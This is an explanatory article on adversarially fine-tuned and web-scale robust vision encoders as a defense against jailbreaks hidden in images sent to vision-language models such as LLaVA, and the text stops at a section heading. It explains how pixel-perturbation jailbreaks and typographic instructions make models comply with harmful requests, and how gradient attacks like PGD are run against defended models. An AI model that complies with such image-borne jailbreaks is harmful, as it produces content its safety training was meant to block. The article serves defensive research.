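# Adversarially robust vision encoders as a defense against image-borne jailbreaks

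## How an image reaches the language model and how it can carry a jailbreak

A vision-language model (VLM) joins a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, so that it can answer prompts about pictures. Developers train the language model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite that training, and an attacker can place one in the image as well as in the text. One proposed defense leaves the language model unchanged and replaces the vision encoder with a robust encoder, which is trained to keep its output nearly constant under small pixel changes, even those chosen to alter it most. How much this helps depends on what the encoder passes to the language model and on how many jailbreaks rely on small pixel changes.

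### From pixels to tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open VLM on which researchers have tested many robust encoders. It is old and weak by the standards of late 2026, but its design is public and about as simple as a VLM can be. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents LLaVA's combination of a vision encoder, a shallow projection layer and a language model as the minimal template for a VLM.

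Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5, the improved version, a photograph of a train and asks what colour it is. The software pads the photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, and produces one vector for each patch, 576 in all according to *Imp* (2024), a paper on small VLMs. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers. The language model, Vicuna, represents every word fragment as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the projection layer has to convert from one size to the other (*OnceSelect* (2026) documents both figures). In the original LLaVA this layer is a single matrix W:

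H = W · Z

where Z stands for the encoder's vectors and H for the resulting "visual tokens". LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network in place of the matrix. The visual tokens then join the word vectors of the question in one sequence, and Vicuna writes its answer one token at a time. Vicuna never receives the pixels. Everything it gets from the photograph is in those 576 vectors.

The encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. For a batch of N image-caption pairs, an image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item. Training then scores all N × N combinations by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If sᵢⱼ is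 the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

which is small when the true caption scores well above all the others. The temperature τ, which the training also adjusts, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A mirror-image loss does the same for each caption across all images, and training minimises the average of the two. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, every step involves more than a billion wrong pairings. CLIP picked up a wide range of skills from this one task, and reading printed text was among them.

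LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and keeps its weights frozen throughout training. The first training stage uses 595,000 image-caption pairs and updates only the projection matrix. The second stage updates both the matrix and the language model, using examples of questions and answers about images.

One reason to freeze the encoder is the amount of computation needed to train it. The CLIP model behind LLaVA took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained LLaVA-1.5 in about 26 hours on eight. CLIP therefore took hundreds of times as many processor-hours, though the comparison is rough because the processors were of different generations.

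Freezing the encoder also makes the defense possible. The projection layer and the language model are adapted to one encoder's vectors, so a different encoder will work in the finished VLM if it produces nearly the same vectors for ordinary images. Swapping in a new encoder without retraining anything else is called a plug-in replacement. Freezing also helps attackers, because CLIP's weights are public and many VLMs contain the identical encoder. Not all VLMs freeze the encoder, however. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that newer ones may train it along with the rest of the model.

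### Why refusals may not respond to an image

Developers teach refusals mostly with text. LLaVA's second training stage used 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about photographs, none of them intended to teach refusal. The VLM largely inherits its ability to refuse from its language model, and that ability helps only if visual tokens trigger it as harmful words would.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested how often ten VLMs refuse harmful requests carried by an image. They used a neutral prompt asking for the steps of the activity shown, so that any harmful content had to come from the image. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the image depicted something harmful, and from 62% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as written text. These models seem to refuse more readily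 when the harmful content is written in the image than when it is depicted.

Li and colleagues then searched for the individual neurons that drive refusals of harmful text and found between 48 and 130 per model. Holding these at the values they take on safe prompts cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and cut refusals by about 20 points when only the picture was harmful. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. So even when a VLM refuses because of a picture, it appears to rely largely on mechanisms it learned from text. The behavioural results are limited to 472 requests that Li and colleagues selected because models reliably refuse them in writing.

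*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In its experiments, the visual tokens of successful jailbreaks were farther than those of refused ones from the region of the language model's vector space that unsafe words occupy. This is a correlation, but like the neuron results, it is consistent with the projection layer carrying over the general meaning of the image and losing whatever would have marked it as dangerous.

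Attaching an image can make a model refuse more often, even when the image is blank. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white picture to harmless prompts that sound sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them as plain text and 63% with the picture, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (16% and 13%). On a matched set of harmful prompts, the blank picture reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points, although it increased them on two open models. Comparing an attack image with no image therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of having an attachment, so the proper baseline is an ordinary image.

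### Two kinds of image-borne jailbreak

A pixel-perturbation jailbreak is an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised so that the model complies with harmful requests. The changes carry no meaning for a person. Schlarmann and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with a harmless example, a photograph of a train. LLaVA correctly describes the original as a train on the tracks, but after changes too small for most viewers to notice, it answers "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." With the original CLIP encoder, the attack worked on all 25 test images for each of six target sentences.

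Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that such changes can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They optimised an image to make a small set of hateful sentences more probable as output. This single image also made the model comply with many kinds of harmful instruction that had played no part in the optimisation. They observed the effect in three VLMs, and images made for one model worked to some degree on the others.

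Qi and colleagues explain that images are easier to attack than text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use calculus to work out how to change them, whereas words are discrete and the attacker has to try out substitutions. An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. In MiniGPT-4, one of the VLMs they attacked, an image occupies 32 tokens and can have about 10^362,507 different values, against at most 10^128 for a text of the same length. Their text attack needed roughly 12 times as much computation as their image attack.

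A typographic instruction is a request written in the image as text that a person can read. For example, suppose a photo of a train platform includes a sign that reads "Name three cities that begin with B", and the user types only "Do what the sign asks". A capable VLM will name three cities. An attacker writes a harmful request in the image instead, hoping the model will refuse it less reliably than it would refuse the same words in the prompt.

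*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) makes a similar distinction between "optimization-based" and "generation-based" attacks, though its second class also includes synthetic pictures of harmful scenes. Some attacks, such as HADES, combine written words with optimised pixels, but the distinction is still the right one for judging an encoder. In a pixel-perturbation jailbreak, the encoder makes an error by producing very different vectors for two pictures that look alike to a person. When the image contains a typographic instruction, the encoder encodes the written words correctly and passes their content on without making that kind of error.

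### The perturbation budget and the search within it

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can train or test against it. The usual one is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left side stands for the largest change found anywhere in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and so 150,528 values in total. Each runs from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets every one of them move up or down by 4 steps, about 1.6% of the range. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and think a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention. Jailbreak studies often allow more. Qi and colleagues used 16/255, about 6% of the range, in their main example, and also ran attacks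 with no limit at all.

Small changes to pixel values can have a large effect because the budget limits how much each value changes but not how many values change. In a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving every value by ε in the direction that increases the sum shifts it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 150,528 weights, many small contributions add up, whereas random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Over small changes to the image, a vision encoder behaves enough like a weighted sum for the same reasoning to apply.

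Written words exceed such a budget. Black letters on a white sign, for example, change the values of the pixels they cover by nearly the full range.

To find the worst change within the budget, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard method. It repeats one step:

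xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ]

Here L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the probability of a chosen answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase L, and PGD moves each value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and reached similar values of L each time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

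That was too optimistic, because the method sometimes performs poorly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size α as one cause. Their automatic version, APGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If too few of the recent steps have helped, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein combined APGD with other attacks and re-tested more than 50 published, supposedly robust image classifiers. All but one were less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. A robustness figure is therefore reliable only if the attack used to measure it was strong, since a weak attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable.

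### What the attacker knows and how researchers keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the defended model and optimises the image on that model. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the image on another model and reuses it. Transfer works well between VLMs that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made images to ruin the captions of OpenFlamingo, a VLM with a different language model from LLaVA but the same CLIP encoder. When they showed these images to LLaVA, its caption score fell from about 115 to 25.5. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and optimises the attack through it. When a robust encoder is a plug-in replacement for CLIP, testing it with images made against the original CLIP shows only whether old attacks still work. Such a test gives little evidence about how well the encoder resists an attacker who has downloaded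 it.

The main measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers, so it means little unless the judge is identified. Zhang and colleagues use 100 prompts and an automatic classifier called HarmBench, while Li and colleagues have GPT-4o label each answer as a refusal or not. These two measures can give different results, because an answer that does not refuse may still be too vague or confused to do harm.

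A defense can lower clean accuracy, which is a model's performance on images that nobody has attacked. Researchers often measure this performance with CIDEr or VQA (visual question answering) accuracy. CIDEr scores a caption by the words and short phrases it shares with captions that people wrote for the same image, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the collection. Scores can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5 with its original encoder, for example, scores 115.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. VQA accuracy compares a short answer with those of ten people. An answer that at least three of them gave earns full credit, and an answer that one or two gave earns partial credit. Researchers also use both measures on attacked images to see how much of the performance remains.

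Robust encoders such as TeCoA and FARE, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, are trained against perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget. Which of the two kinds of image-borne jailbreak does such an encoder address, how well does it work against a capable attacker, and how much clean accuracy does it lose?

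## Adversarial fine-tuning of a finished CLIP encoder

Robust encoders come from adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging perturbed images that a search can find. Researchers can train a model this way from scratch, but *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes doing so as computationally intensive. Most work instead starts from the finished CLIP encoder and briefly adjusts its weights, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. The methods share one training loop and differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss largely determines whether the new encoder still works with a VLM built around the old one.

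### The training loop

Let φ be the encoder in training, x an ordinary image, z a perturbed version of it and L the loss. Adversarial fine-tuning looks for the encoder weights that solve

min over φ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(φ, z, xᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that does most harm. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep even this worst case small. Nobody can solve either exactly, so the training program alternates between them. In the version that Schlarmann and colleagues used, one round goes as follows:

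1. The program draws 128 images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes.
2. It holds the encoder's weights still and runs ten PGD steps of size 1/255 on each image to raise the loss.
3. It holds the perturbed images still and moves the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
4. It throws the perturbed images away and draws the next batch.

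The program has to search again each time the weights change, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

Schlarmann and colleagues made only two passes over ImageNet, which by their estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. A rough count gives a similar figure: two passes over 1.28 million images, with ten PGD steps and one weight update for each, come to about 28 million rounds of computation, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's original 32 passes over 400 million images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained each encoder once with ε = 2/255 and once with ε = 4/255. They mark this budget with a superscript, so FARE⁴ is the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

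### Matching images to class names

The first method of this kind for CLIP was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced to protect image classification. CLIP can sort images into classes without any further training. Its text encoder ψ turns a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" into a vector for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. If tₖ is the phrase for class k, the score of that class is

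fₖ(z) = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))

and TeCoA's loss for an image of class y is the cross-entropy of these scores:

L = −log [ exp(f_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(z)) ]

This loss has the same form as CLIP's original loss but uses the 1,000 ImageNet class phrases instead of the captions in a batch. The attacker's step pushes the image vector away from the right phrase and towards wrong ones, and the defender's step pulls it back. Mao and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 percentage points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

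The original TeCoA work trained a smaller CLIP model than the one in LLaVA, using two PGD steps and perturbations limited to 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore used the recipe above to train their own TeCoA encoders at LLaVA's CLIP size, ViT-L/14. Most of the TeCoA scores that later papers quote for LLaVA come from these encoders.

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two faults in TeCoA as a plug-in replacement. One is that its loss depends only on where an image vector lies relative to 1,000 fixed phrases, so a photo of a cat on a sofa and a photo of a cat on a roof could end up with the same vector without raising the loss. That doesn't matter for classifying cats, but a language model couldn't use that vector to tell the two scenes apart. On ordinary images, TeCoA⁴ matches the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but average accuracy across 13 other datasets falls from 73.1%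 to 54.2%.

The perturbations that TeCoA trains on have the same narrow focus. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured how far different attacks move ImageNet images away from their class phrase and from a detailed caption. Clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 to the phrase and 0.313 to the caption. Attacks on TeCoA's loss cut similarity to the phrase to 0.120, but similarity to the caption only to 0.203. Training on these images therefore gives an encoder more practice at protecting the class name than at protecting the rest of the picture's content.

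The other fault is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Suppose the encoder's vectors had only two numbers, and the class phrase had the vector (1, 0). If the original encoder gave (3, 4) for a photo, the image vector would have length 5 and the cosine would be 3/5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning changed the output to (6, 8), the length would be 10 and the cosine would still be 6/10 = 0.6, so TeCoA's loss would be the same. But a VLM's projection layer uses the numbers themselves. A row of the projection matrix that adds the two numbers would now produce 14 instead of the 7 that the language model was trained to use. Retraining the projection layer could fix this, but the encoder would then no longer be a plug-in replacement.

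### Staying close to the original encoder

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed instead, does without class names and the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and uses the copy's output for the clean image as the target:

L = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The right-hand side is the squared distance between two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences of their entries. In the example above it would be 3² + 4² = 25, so FARE penalises a change of length that TeCoA ignores. The formula also covers clean accuracy. The budget includes the unchanged image, so the distance between the new and old outputs for that image cannot exceed the worst case. If training drives the worst case towards zero, the new encoder reproduces the old one on ordinary images and resists perturbations.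 Because the method needs no labels, it can train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

Their Theorem 3.1 connects this distance to CLIP's similarity scores. For any image x and text t,

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

The proof uses the fact that a cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The two cosines have the same text vector, so they cannot differ by more than the distance between the two scaled image vectors. That distance is at most the sum of the shift between the original image vectors and the difference between their lengths, divided by the length of one of them. The difference in length cannot be larger than the shift, so the distance is at most twice the shift divided by that length. The argument works with either vector's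 length, and the theorem uses the larger one because it gives the smaller bound.

If both vectors have a length of at least 10 and fine-tuning has moved the output by a distance of 1, the similarity to any text changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. A change of that size could easily put a wrong class first, since the images that Waseda and colleagues measured had an average similarity of only 0.285 to their own class phrase. Still, the theorem shows that the possible damage shrinks in proportion to the shift, so reducing FARE's loss is a sensible way to preserve CLIP's abilities. The same bound holds when φ receives a perturbed image, because the proof doesn't require both vectors to come from the same image. But nothing guarantees that the shift is small for an image outside the training set.

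CLIP's encoder produces one vector per patch and a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. FARE's loss applies only to the class token, whereas LLaVA takes its vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so the loss constrains LLaVA's input only indirectly, through shared weights. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried a loss over all the tokens, which took more memory and computation and did not improve the results. TeCoA's loss also acts on the class token, so the argument about vector length is a plausible but unproven explanation for TeCoA's weakness in LLaVA.

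### Matching directions alone

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, object to FARE's squared distance. They argue that distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly uniform, so a perturbed image may seem about as far from its original as an unrelated image does. Sim-CLIP instead feeds the clean and perturbed images through the same encoder and trains it to increase the cosine similarity between the two output vectors.

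A loss that only asks for agreement has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. This is known as collapse. FARE is safe from it because its target comes from a frozen encoder, but in Sim-CLIP both vectors come from the encoder in training. Hossain and Imteaj try to prevent collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one vector as a constant while the program works out how to change the other. The loss does this both ways and takes the average:

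L = ½ [ −cos(p, stop(c)) − cos(c, stop(p)) ]

As written, this formula offers no protection against collapse. Its first half gives the part of the gradient that runs through the perturbed image, and its second half gives the part that runs through the clean image. Their sum is exactly half the gradient of the plain loss −cos(p, c), so training moves in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient. Unless the training code includes a step that the formula omits, Sim-CLIP probably avoids collapse because it starts from a finished CLIP and makes only two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights).

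The objection to squared distance is weak as well. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2·cos, so anything that makes distances uninformative in many dimensions does the same to angles. The choice of measure also made little difference in FARE's own tests. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced squared distance with the sum of absolute differences on a smaller encoder, average accuracy under attack on datasets outside ImageNet stayed at 21.9%. The important differences from FARE are that Sim-CLIP ignores vector length, as TeCoA does, and has no frozen copy of CLIP to keep its output close to the original.

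In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, LLaVA captions attacked COCO photographs better with Sim-CLIP⁴ than with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴, although one would expect Sim-CLIP⁴ to fit badly into a finished VLM. The CIDEr scores at 4/255 are 90.3 for Sim-CLIP⁴, 83.5 for FARE⁴ and 75.6 for TeCoA⁴. If that ranking is right, dependence on class names was the more serious of TeCoA's two faults. Hossain and Imteaj later used the same loss against jailbreaks under the name Sim-CLIP+.

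### How LLaVA performs under attack

To compare encoders inside a VLM, Schlarmann and colleagues put each one into LLaVA-1.5 as a plug-in replacement and attacked the whole system. The attacker only has to make the answer wrong, which is easier than forcing a particular answer. The attack runs 100 steps of APGD against several correct captions or answers, drops the images on which it has succeeded, and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic. The test uses 500 images each from COCO and Flickr30k for captioning, VQAv2 for general questions about photographs, and TextVQA for questions about text in them.

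Under attack at a budget of 4/255, LLaVA averages 1.0 over the four datasets with the original CLIP, 24.0 with TeCoA⁴ and 26.3 with FARE⁴. These averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages of correct answers, and CIDEr's larger scale gives captioning more weight. Most of FARE⁴'s lead comes from captioning, and it is slightly behind TeCoA⁴ on VQAv2, with 30.5% against 31.7%. FARE⁴ has a clearer advantage on unattacked images, where it averages 65.0, compared with 55.2 for TeCoA⁴ and 76.2 for the original CLIP.

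Even the better encoder gives only partial protection. The attack cuts the COCO score of LLaVA with FARE⁴ from 102.4 to 40.9. That is far above the 3.1 that remains with the original encoder, but many of the captions must still be poor.

The same encoder seems nearly invulnerable if the attacker does not adapt. When Schlarmann and colleagues reused images they had optimised against LLaVA with the original CLIP, LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 105.3, about as much as on clean photographs. The budget was 4/255 in both tests, so the drop from 105.3 to 40.9 comes entirely from optimising the images against the defended model.

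Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks may differ in strength. FARE⁴ scores 40.9 on COCO at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test and 83.5 in Hossain and Imteaj's, with the same VLM and nominally the same budget. The undefended CLIP also does better in the second test (13.5 against 3.1), which suggests that the attack was weaker. Some of the robust encoders in the second test also beat the original CLIP on clean COCO images, which Schlarmann and colleagues did not find. Hossain and Imteaj's ranking of the encoders may still be informative, but their scores probably overstate how well any of these encoders would do against a strong attack.

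### What newer losses add

TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP date from 2022 to 2024 and now serve mostly as baselines. Some later methods keep TeCoA's class names and add to them. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original model, and TGA-ZSR uses text to steer the encoder's attention. *AGFT* (2026) also lists GLADIATOR, which spreads the encoder's features over more independent directions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* replaces the fixed phrase for each class with richer text when generating the perturbed images.

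It is unclear how much such additions help, because results for the same method vary widely between research groups. At 4/255, Waseda and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR kept an average of 10.3% accuracy outside ImageNet, compared with 21.8% for TeCoA. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the two nearly equal, at 23.3% and 23.0%, on a slightly different encoder. One possible reason is a difference in training settings. For its comparison, *AGFT* had to choose a new learning rate for PMG-AFT because the original setting came from a smaller dataset.

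#### Captions

A second group of methods keeps FARE's loss and adds a term based on full captions. Waseda and colleagues call their version QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning). They had a VLM write a description of about 50 words for every ImageNet image, and their loss is

L = ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² − λ · log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tⱼ))/τ) ]

where t is the image's own caption, the tⱼ are all the captions in the batch and λ = 10. The attacker's step now also looks for perturbations that contradict the caption, and these lower the similarity between image and caption to 0.091, compared with 0.157 for FARE's perturbations.

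On ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, this raised average accuracy under attack from FARE's 22.4% to 25.8% over 16 datasets outside ImageNet. Using class names instead of captions gave 23.3%. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%.

The advantage disappears on ViT-L/14, the size that LLaVA uses, where QT-AFT averages 24.7% over 12 datasets and FARE averages 25.5%. This is due to one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue image shows a tumour. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, as would be expected if it gave every image the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points, so captions may still help a little at this size. QT-AFT also classifies clean images better than FARE.

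Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tested a similar idea inside LLaVA. Their method, DAFT, also adds a caption term to FARE's squared distance, but it compares the right caption with only one wrong caption, the one in the batch that most resembles the perturbed image. This term is zero once the right caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. When they used the least similar caption instead, the encoder learned almost nothing, and its average classification accuracy under attack was 0.2%.

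DAFT was trained on COCO, which has human-written captions, and the older methods were retrained on the same images. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, LLaVA with DAFT averages 32.7 on captioning and 24.5% on four question-answering datasets, compared with 30.6 and 23.6% with FARE. On clean images, DAFT scores slightly lower than FARE. In a test at 2/255, training with only the caption term gave a captioning score of 30.1. Using only FARE's term, which keeps the encoder close to the original, gave 39.2, and using both gave 41.5. Most of the robustness therefore comes from FARE's term, and the captions add a little.

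#### Answers

FARE and the caption methods all judge the encoder by its output vector. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, judge it by what a language model writes. They borrow preference optimisation, a technique that developers use to make a language model favour good answers over bad ones. The program attaches the encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters and asks it to describe both a clean image x and a perturbed version z. The description a of the clean image counts as the preferred answer and the description b of the perturbed image as the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

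L₁ = −log σ( β · log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β · log[π(b|z)/π₀(b|z)] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the correct description of the clean image becomes more likely than it was at the start and the wrong description of the perturbed image becomes less likely. According to Liu and colleagues, this preserves clean performance but adds little robustness, so they add a second part, L₂ = −log π(a|z), which trains the model to give the clean image's description when it receives the perturbed image. L₂ follows the same principle as FARE but applies it to the answer instead of the vector.

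Only the encoder's weights change during this training, so the result can still replace the original encoder in much larger VLMs. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA averages 28.6 with AdPO⁴, 2.3 points more than with FARE⁴, and its clean scores are also higher. COCO captions account for about three quarters of the net gain under attack. The total loss is L₁ + λL₂. Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of λ, writing in one place that a larger value increases robustness and in another that it improves clean performance. The formula suggests that it increases robustness.

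#### Merged encoders

TeCoA protects ImageNet's classes better than FARE, but FARE is better at most other things. Nguyen and colleagues try to combine the two with CARE, which trains two copies of CLIP side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the copies on clean images to keep them from drifting apart. After every update, a third set of weights moves 0.1% of the way towards the average of the two. Only this third encoder goes into the VLM, so the finished system runs no slower than before.

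Liu et al. and Nguyen et al. report the same scores for CLIP, TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ as Schlarmann et al., so their results can go into one table. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores under attack at 4/255, measured by CIDEr for the first two datasets and percent accuracy for the next two.

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
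| TeCoA⁴ | 35.3 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 40.9 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 |
| CARE⁴ | 40.5 | 23.2 | 11.1 | 34.8 | 27.4 |
| AdPO⁴ | 47.8 | 24.1 | 10.1 | 32.4 | 28.6 |

CARE⁴ matches FARE⁴ on captions and beats it by 4.3 points on VQAv2. Merging may not account for the whole gain, because Nguyen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as the one used for the TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ encoders in the table. Schlarmann and colleagues had tried raising FARE's learning rate tenfold on a smaller encoder. This increased ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but they decided against it because clean accuracy on other datasets fell.

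Differences of one or two points in this table may also be partly chance, since each attacked score is based on 500 images. Such scores can be erratic. In Liu and colleagues' results for OpenFlamingo, the encoder trained at 2/255 withstands attacks at 4/255 better than the one trained at 4/255, with averages of 17.9 and 16.2. In LLaVA the order is reversed, and the gap is more than five points. The improvement from 1.0 to 24 or more is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the newer methods is still uncertain.

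## Robust encoders trained at web scale and built into the model

TeCoA, FARE and their successors fine-tune a pretrained CLIP, and as plug-in replacements they have to work with a projection layer and a language model trained on the original CLIP's vectors. Developers can avoid this constraint by adversarially training an encoder on billions of captioned images, then training the rest of the VLM on its vectors. This costs far more than fine-tuning, but the resulting VLMs keep much more of their performance under attack.

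### The case against staying close to CLIP

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, argue that preserving CLIP's abilities limits how robust an encoder can become. FARE makes only two passes over ImageNet because longer or harsher training would move its vectors away from the ones the language model was trained on. The encoder therefore gets little training against attacks. They also point out that the language model cannot adapt to the new vectors when the encoder is a plug-in replacement.

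FARE's fixed target may also impose a more basic limit. Suppose part of CLIP's vector for a dog photo depends on the fur's fine texture, and a change of 4/255 can erase that texture. No encoder can then recover that part of the vector from the perturbed photo, but FARE's loss still counts the difference as an error. An encoder without a fixed target could learn to rely on the dog's shape instead, and the language model could learn to use that information.

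*LORE*, a fine-tuning method, is based on the opposite view. It limits how far the encoder's vectors may move from the originals, and in its experiments robustness improves with little loss of clean accuracy. The two positions are compatible. When training starts from a finished CLIP and is short, staying close to the original is an easy way to keep what CLIP has learned. With enough data, an encoder can relearn the same abilities while it becomes robust.

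### ΔCLIP: adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this at large scale in *Double Visual Defense* with a model called ΔCLIP. They computed CLIP's contrastive loss on perturbed images. The attack step changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the training step adjusts the encoder to restore the right matches. TeCoA does the same with class phrases, but training on captions teaches ΔCLIP to protect more of a picture's content. The loss has no term that keeps ΔCLIP's vectors close to those of the original CLIP.

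The training data came from DataComp-1B, a collection of images and text from the internet. Wang and colleagues mixed the original captions in equal parts with captions written by a language model. They first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it. They also added a loss for generating captions, because early experiments suggested that it improved clean performance and robustness.

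By their estimate, adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training, which is already expensive. They saved most of this by starting with small images:

| Stage | Image size in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

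With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image has 64 patches in the first stage and 576 in the last. The first stage therefore accounts for 89% of the images but only about half of the computation, estimated as the number of patches times the number of passes through the network. In total, ΔCLIP processed about 2,250 times as many images as FARE. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

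Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP correctly classifies 60.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 35.4% for FARE⁴. The gap is much larger on some datasets that the fine-tuned encoders were not trained on. On a collection of car models, ΔCLIP scores 88.0% and FARE⁴ 12.7%. This pattern is consistent with Wang and colleagues' suspicion that short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. But web-scale data did not help on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, ΔCLIP scores 5.0% under attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

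### Adversarial instruction tuning

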